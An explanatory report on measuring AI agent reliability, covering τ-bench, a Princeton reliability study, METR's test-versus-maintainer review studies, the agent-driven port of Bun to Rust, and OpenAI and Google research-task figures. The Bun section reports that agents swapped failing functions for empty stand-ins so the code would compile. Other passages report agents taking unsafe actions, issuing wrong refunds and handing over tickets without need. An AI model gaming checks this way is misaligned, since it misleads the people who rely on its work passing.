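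*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. Customers with the same claim then get different answers, and the airline may be legally liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for inaccurate information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites the case as a reliability failure.

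### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* has an agent work in customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy, a database of customers and orders, and tools for reading and changing the records. A second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent doesn't see the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

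When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information, such as the amount of a refund. The customer model words its messages differently each time, so repeated attempts at a task resemble different people making the same request. The benchmark's pass^k metric measures how often an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

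The scoring misjudges some attempts. An agent can pass after making a return without asking the customer to confirm it, even though the policy requires confirmation. A careful agent can also fail if it uses its tool for transferring the customer to a person. When the correct final state includes a refund, a transfer counts as a failure because it leaves the database unchanged.

In 2024, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of attempts at the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same 61.2% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

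In 55% of the 36 retail failures that the researchers examined, the agent got a detail wrong, such as the choice of replacement lamp or the total price. In another 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it dealt with only part of the request. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its success rate on airline tasks from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks the rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was apparently enough for most of its successes there.

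*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds technical-support tasks in which the customer can also use tools. On its airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* leaderboard with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, apparently a copy from another date, lists Claude Fable 5 at 79.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 78.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 78.7%. The ranking means little because the standard deviation for Fable 5 alone is 2.6 percentage points. OpenRouter passes requests on to companies that host models, and it uses the test to compare those companies rather than the models' abilities.

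These agents differ more clearly in price than in success rate. Fable 5 costs $0.92 per task and Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.16. Even if the 1.2-percentage-point difference in success rate is real, Fable 5 is worth the extra $0.76 only when the value of a success plus the loss from a failure exceeds about $63.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure what an average success rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included.

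The evaluation used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. The evaluation included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys required cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeds in 52.8% of attempts on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the 26 that were kept.

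The study divides reliability into four dimensions, which it takes from aviation and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency is how similar repeated attempts are in their results, their steps and their cost. The protocol calls for five runs of each task.
- Robustness is how much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded each instruction five times, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.
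- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After finishing a task, the agent rates how likely it is to have succeeded.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do. A language model reads the record of each attempt and looks for violations such as a wrong refund or a missing identity check.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic mistake.

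### Calculating consistency

For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, outcome consistency is:

(2p − 1)²

A benchmark's score is the mean of its task scores. A task scores 0 at p = 0.5, because the outcome of the next attempt is unpredictable. It scores 0.8², or 0.64, at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The airline agent that approves a refund three times in five has p = 0.6 and scores only 0.04.

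The formula rescales the chance that two attempts at the same task have the same outcome. That chance is 50% at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0.9 and 100% at p = 1. It is also 100% at p = 0, so an agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.64, while one that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1, although their average success rates are the same.

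Testers have to estimate p, the probability of success, from the share of runs that succeed, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true p of 0.5 gets an average consistency score of 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

The researchers publish their scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The percentages for the airline tasks are consistent with three runs per task, although the paper describes five. If each task was run three times, a model's success rate and consistency score are enough to estimate how many of the 26 tasks it passed every time.

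| Model | Success rate over attempts | Outcome consistency | Passed every time | Mixed results | Failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 18–19 | 6 | 1–2 |

Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, is almost as consistent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it fails most tasks on every attempt. A company could handle consistent failures by finding them in testing and sending those requests to staff. If nobody noticed them, every customer who made one of those requests would get the wrong result. Tasks with mixed results are harder to handle, because an agent may pass one in testing and then fail it with a customer.

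### Two years of progress

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates rose steadily. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On the airline tasks, overall reliability is 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.89 for GPT-5.5, whose success rate is nearly four times as high. Predictability accounts for about five sixths of the increase in reliability, and robustness did not improve.

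This comparison understates the progress that matters to a company that wants to use an agent unattended. Haiku's starting score of 0.70 includes credit for failing in the same way each time and for failing just as often when tools break. The number of airline tasks passed in all three runs rose from at most three to at least 18. An agent that rarely succeeds can still score well on consistency, so a smaller rise in consistency than in success rate does not show that dependable work improved less.

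The individual scores are more useful than the overall one. Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but some still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its normal success rate on reworded airline tasks, which would mean a fall from 82% to about 69%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of approaching a task.

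Rule violations became rarer, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 still broke a rule in 6.4% of attempts, or five out of 78 if each task was run three times. Its violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so at least one must have been high.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the requests for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence ratings give an AUROC of about 0.5.

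An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without helping anyone find its failures. If the agent succeeds on 80% of requests and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings are the same for successes and failures.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but it had stagnated on GAIA and become worse in some of the newest models. Google's models on GAIA, with scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, are a clear case:

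| Model | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Some of the progress in calibration may just reflect higher success rates. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and results, so an agent that reports complete certainty every time has a calibration score equal to its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash is very close to this, with a calibration score of 0.79 and a success rate of 79.2% on GAIA, and 0.81 and 80.8% on the airline tasks. Its discrimination on the airline tasks is 0.52, barely better than guessing.

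GPT-5.5 does better there, with a calibration score of 0.89 and a discrimination score of 0.72, compared with 0.73 and 0.57 for GPT-5.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is based on only about 16 failed attempts, so it could easily be off by a fair amount.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Good discrimination would let a company leave most requests to the agent and give staff only those the agent is likely to get wrong. Suppose 100 requests arrive and the agent would handle 80 correctly. A correct result is worth 100, a staff member always gets the request right and costs 50 per request, and the agent costs nothing to run. The company passes the 25 requests with the lowest confidence to staff before the agent acts.

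With a discrimination score of 0.5, those 25 requests are a random sample and contain five of the 20 failures. The other 15 failures reach customers. With a score of 0.72, the 25 could contain 12 failures and 13 requests that the agent would have handled correctly. The agent then handles the other 75 alone and gets 67 right, a success rate of 89%. With perfect discrimination, all 20 failures go to staff.

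The table shows the total value of the 100 requests for two different losses from a failure.

| How the company divides the work | Failures that take effect | Total value, loss of 100 each | Total value, loss of 900 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything | 20 | 6,000 | −10,000 |
| 25 to staff, discrimination 0.5 | 15 | 5,750 | −6,250 |
| 25 to staff, discrimination 0.72 | 8 | 7,150 | 750 |
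| 25 to staff, perfect discrimination | 0 | 8,750 | 8,750 |
| Staff do everything | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If a failure costs 100, handing over requests at random is worse than leaving them all to the agent, because staff spend most of their time on requests the agent would have handled correctly. With a score of 0.72, handing over becomes worthwhile. If a failure costs 900, having staff do everything is better than using the same agent. The agent succeeds on 89% of the requests it keeps, but it would need to succeed on more than 95% to beat a person who never fails.

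The study's confidence ratings come too late for this use, because the agents gave them after finishing the task, when a real agent would already have issued the refund. A company needs a rating before the agent changes any record, and the study did not test whether agents can judge their chances of success as well at that point.

Companies can also give the agent rules about which requests always need a person. The vendor Adelante reports that, in its own test on support tickets, GPT-5.5 resolved about 95% of the tickets it could solve. It handed over every ticket that required a person, and unnecessarily handed over about 5%. Tickets that need a person may be easier for an agent to recognise than its own mistakes. In Adelante's test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model handed over all 24 tickets that needed a person in each of two runs, but it took three unsafe actions. Each occurred in only one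 run, so a single run would have missed at least one of them.

Pan and colleagues argue that an agent should get credit for recognising that its reasoning is incomplete and passing the case to a person. An agent that does this on a τ-bench task requiring a refund gets no credit, so a company that selects agents by τ-bench score alone might choose one that guesses.

### Does greater ability make reliability redundant?

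Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and a different scaffold could change the results. The language model used to judge safety can be wrong. Where possible, they used the setting that makes a model's output least random, so agents with other settings may be less consistent than the ones tested.

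The small number of airline tasks also limits how well the scores can support a decision to approve an agent. Even if an agent succeeded every time on all 26 tasks, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it can handle more than 89% of similar tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until models are perfect, two with similar success rates can differ greatly in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. The researchers are answering the objection that developers only need to make models more capable, since a model that always succeeds is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting complete certainty. They accept this argument for a perfect model.

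The consistency formula shows that a model's average success rate must be close to perfect to guarantee consistent outcomes. If the average success rate is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At an 80% success rate, roughly the current level on the airline tasks, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

The objection is therefore right about consistency at very high success rates, but not about the other dimensions. An agent with a 99% success rate on ordinary requests may do much worse when customers phrase them differently. Even on ordinary requests, it would make 100 mistakes in 10,000, and a high consistency score would not help the company find them before they reached customers.

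## Coding agents whose changes must be accepted by maintainers

In open-source projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests, and maintainers, the people responsible for the project's code, decide whether to merge them into the main version. Maintainers often refuse changes that pass every automated test, so an agent's success rate depends on whether success means passing the tests or being accepted by a maintainer. In a March 2026 METR study, about 56% of agents' changes passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 21%.

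### How SWE-bench scores a change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description and the code as it was before somebody fixed it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a program then applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the original fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else.

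The original developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests may reject a different solution that also works. They may also accept a faulty solution, because they cover only the cases the developer thought of. The tests don't check whether the code is readable, the documentation is up to date, the change follows the project's conventions, or the agent has written adequate tests of its own.

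Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, and the company had stopped running the benchmark on new models. If Epoch's estimate was right, Opus 5 passed the tests on at least ten flawed problems. Some of the flaws may be harmless, but models could also have learned the original fixes in training, since they are public. A score of 97% is therefore weak evidence that an agent could solve 97% of new problems.

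### METR's first comparison of tests and review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests, which it did not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, one per task, and found none ready to merge.

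Four of the 15 passed the tests. One still had an error in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four changes are a very small sample. Even if maintainers could merge half of the agent's test-passing changes, there would be a 6% chance that a sample of four contained no mergeable ones. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

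A change that is not ready to merge may still save time. Across all 15 changes, the estimated time to fix one was 42 minutes, compared with 78 minutes to do the task by hand. These estimates are rough, though, and an earlier METR experiment found that experienced developers on similar projects worked more slowly when they used AI.

### Maintainers judge SWE-bench changes

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, covering 95 problems. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or request corrections, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

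The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to compare them with human work.

The five models passed the tests on between 30 and 63 of the 95 problems, or about 56% on average. METR reports that the share the maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower. The success rate by the maintainers' standard is a product of two shares:

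accepted share = share that passes the tests × share of passing changes that maintainers accept

With METR's averages, this is 56% × 37%, or about 21%. Maintainers also reject some human fixes, and adjusting for that raises the 37% to about 55% and the product to about 31%. METR itself calculates an adjusted gap of 24 percentage points between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate.

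The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people, but the unadjusted one is more useful to an operator who needs these maintainers to accept changes, because a rejected change needs more work whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The formula assumes that maintainers would refuse every change that fails the tests. METR checked this on a small sample covering 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

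METR also calculated time horizons from both kinds of judgement:

| Model | Problems passed by tests, out of 95 | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

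GPT-5 ranks second by tests but ties for last by maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The exact horizons are uncertain because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The maintainers' column also appears to use unadjusted decisions, which makes the fall look larger than it would in a comparison with people.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing changes that had passed the tests: some did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 hardly changed the acceptance rate, but many more of the failures were only about code quality. This is progress for unattended use, because badly written code that works does less immediate harm than broken code.

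The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where only one maintainer reviewed the changes.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

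### Results for newer models

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR has not repeated the study with a model as recent as Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified. That score would fall to 36% if maintainers accepted 37% of its test-passing changes, or to 66% if they accepted 68%, as they did for the human fixes.

Other benchmarks now try to measure quality as well as function. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 projects, with instructions like those an experienced engineer might get. Its "basic" solve rate measures whether the software behaves correctly. The "tasteful" solve rate also uses a separate judge's ratings of qualities such as craftsmanship and whether the change is larger than necessary.

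| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working solutions that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |

More than a third of the working solutions fall short on quality. The last column can't show whether agents have improved since METR's study, because its tasks differ from those in the study and the projects' maintainers do not judge its results.

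Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers defined what they would merge in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a change earns points for meeting criteria but scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Cognition claims that its benchmark passes 81% fewer bad changes than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Because Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, independent maintainers should check that claim.

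### Merge rates in real projects

Unlike either benchmark, merge rates reflect maintainers' actual decisions, but they also depend heavily on where agents are used. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at changes to the files that companies use to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests by agents whose use the contributor had not disclosed, 8.5 percentage points more than for human pull requests. Within the same project, however, the merge rate was four points lower for undisclosed agents than for humans, and more than ten points lower for disclosed agents. The undisclosed agents had a higher overall rate because they were more often working in projects that merge nearly everything.

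A merge also does not show that the agent did the work alone. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that merge decisions alone are not enough to assess an agent. Reviewers often give feedback or correct the code themselves before merging, and they sometimes reject changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. The changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers merged them.

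Passing tests may not show that a change achieved its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged agent changes that were meant to make software faster. Only 18 achieved the intended improvement by the researchers' criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

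### The port of Bun

In May 2026, agents rewrote a very large program, Bun, with much better results than METR's studies would suggest. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes they make doing so.

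The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated it into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

Bun already had a TypeScript test suite, which on Linux runs 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Because these tests check Bun's behavior and don't depend on the language it is written in, the agents could use them unchanged on the Rust version. The old code also specified exactly how the new code should behave, including details that nobody had documented.

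Sumner organised the work into about 50 workflows, each a repeated cycle of writing, review and correction:

1. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others, who did not see its reasoning, looked for mistakes.
3. The compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which agents divided up and fixed.
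4. Agents ran the tests and worked through the failures. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and intervened several times. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code disrupted one another's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. When he later asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop such workarounds. Before merging the port on 14 May, he checked that the tests were really running.

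He could not read all million new lines, so he read many of them next to the original and otherwise checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences. His decision to merge is weaker evidence of quality than METR's blind reviews, because he had supervised the work and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model.

### Problems found after the merge

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 cases where the port had broken something that used to work, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so the program worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. In another, an agent had left in a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects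 exceeded that limit.

Nineteen known errors in more than half a million lines is a small number, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Sumner counted them before the first stable release, so 19 is a minimum. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous automatic testing with unusual inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

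Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the port on 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. The company Prisma tested the port for its hosting service and found that it behaved better than the old release. Prisma also warned that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the parts marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler cannot check every use of memory. About 4% of the Rust code is marked this way.

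Writing the code took 11 days, but the stable release, announced in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticised the team for repeatedly missing its announced release dates. He also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, and 15,800 changes by the project's bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner.

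Later updates fixed many more problems, including 166 in Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (10 October 2026). Some of those bugs were unrelated to the port, so the total is not a count of further translation errors.

### The success rate that code work needs

With a strong test suite, agents can try again until a change passes, so a low success rate mainly adds to the cost. It also adds to the number of undetected failures, because each wrong attempt is another chance for a bad change to slip through. Let p be the agent's success rate over attempts and f the share of wrong changes that pass the tests. If correct changes always pass and attempts are independent, the share of passing changes that are correct is:

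p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table shows the success rate an agent needs if 99% of the changes that pass are to be correct.

| Wrong changes that pass the tests | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 44% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The first row uses METR's maintainer study, where about 44% of the changes that maintainers would not merge passed the tests. Tests that weak lower the required success rate by only one percentage point. A suite that catches 99.9% of wrong changes would make even an unreliable agent useful, if somebody pays for the failed attempts. Nobody has measured f for Bun's suite, but the suite is large and the old program serves as an exact model, so it probably belongs much closer to the bottom of the table.

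When a maintainer reviews each change, the earlier rule for checked work applies. If a review takes a quarter as long as writing the change, maintainers need to accept more than 25% of the changes they review for the agent to save time. The 37% acceptance rate in METR's study would be enough, but only if the tests remove the failing changes first. Without that step, the rate is 21%, and reviewing takes more time than it saves. This calculation ignores the value of rejected changes that are easy to repair, and it assumes that the maintainer notices every error.

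If changes go straight to production, the main concerns are whether the software works and how much damage a failure does. By the first section's formula, an agent with Claude Opus 5.5's basic solve rate of 61.8% is worth using unattended only if the loss from a failure is less than about 1.6 times the value of a success, even if the agent is free to run. Companies can reduce that loss by releasing a change to a few users first and making it easy to undo. Sumner did the first of these with the port, offering it as a test version before the stable release.

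## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google use agents to help build their next models, and both have published figures on how often those agents succeed. The figures cover work that their own researchers needed done, rather than benchmark tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

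Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table shows results from OpenAI's November report. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from a news article about the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
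| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Even 79% is a low rate for unattended use. By the first section's formula, it is enough only if an undetected failure loses less than about 3.8 times what a success is worth. If an agent overlooks a broken training run, the run wastes computing power until somebody notices, and that loss could easily exceed the limit. Checking the agent also takes a lot of work, because a person would have to watch the run too. Agents do worse at launching runs, but a researcher can read the proposed settings before the run starts.

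### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI described its method in a September 2026 report, and the November report uses an updated version. An AI agent reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and classifies each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome it can determine. Task length is an estimate of how long the task would take a person.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could raise or lower the measured success rate. If 30% of tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the others, the success rate over all tasks could be from 32% to 62%. Tasks with clear outcomes, such as code that has to run, may also be easier for agents than tasks that require judgement.

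The classifier can make mistakes too. Suppose it mislabels one in ten successes and one in ten failures. It would then report a true success rate of 45% as 46%, but a true rate of 95% as 86%. A method like this can show that agents are far from reliable, but it would need a very accurate classifier to show that they are reliable enough to work without oversight.

### Success with and without help

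OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. A success rate for supervised agents may therefore include tasks that the agents did not complete on their own.

If agents succeed on 60% of tasks but a researcher intervenes in half of those successes, the agents succeed alone on only 30% of tasks. A research manager may care mostly about the 60%, but an operator who wants to leave the agents unattended can rely only on the 30%.

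The unattended success rate could be somewhat higher than 30%, because a researcher may correct an agent that would have noticed its own mistake a few minutes later. OpenAI's figure also counts a task as having at least one intervention whether the researcher supplied a missing file name or replaced the agent's whole plan.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers told OpenAI that agents still produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. The 46% therefore measures how often an agent gets to a good result without correction along the way, not how often researchers could safely use the result unread.

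### Changes in the tasks that researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the increase since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. A shift towards easier kinds of work could explain much of the rise, but a shift from long tasks to short ones would not, because OpenAI reports separate rates for two ranges of task length.

Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to 39% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 46%, even though the agents have not improved.

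There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI found that researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work agents do best. But researchers also began to delegate more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. To separate the effect of better agents from that of a different mix of work, OpenAI would have to give each new model the same set of tasks.

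### Google's figures

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship model on 30 September. With the model's release, Google published a chart of agents' success rates on internal tasks of different lengths. The chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it does not show how quickly the agents are improving.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says people remain involved even where agents have automated some of the work. The news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but that staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. It adds that a person still reviews every change before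 release.

Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* describes the other 88% of changes as needing human direction or a direct human contribution. So an agent can write most of the code in a project while completing few changes alone. The 11.9% also depends on how many changes staff choose to delegate, so it is not a success rate. If staff became more cautious, it would fall even if the agents were just as good.

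Google concluded that research has not accelerated significantly, based partly on interviews with 12 senior managers and specialists. The company also has an index of 92 tests, on which its models have improved by 0.118 points a month since April. That is about 30% faster than the previous rate of 0.091, but the difference is not statistically significant. Google attributes Argon's above-trend result to more investment and computing power, though the data can't rule out a modest contribution from AI.

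### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used the companies' charts to estimate 80% time horizons for real research work at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

Those six and nine hours come from a rule of thumb Naam uses, not from METR measurements. Under the rule, the 80% horizon doubles for every five points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The early Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. That model is older and comes from another company, but the comparison shows that some of the gap depends on extrapolation.

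Naam raised OpenAI's result to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment makes sense for a comparison with METR, whose tasks are supposed to be solvable. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates of 46% and 35% would become 51% and 39% on the remaining tasks.

The adjustment is less suitable for deciding whether an agent can work without oversight, because researchers will still give unclear instructions and tools will still break. If an agent returns a wrong result instead of asking what the researcher meant, an operator should count that as a failure.

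#### A rough check of the horizons

The logistic curve from METR's method can also convert OpenAI's published success rates into time horizons. The following figures assume that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
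| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

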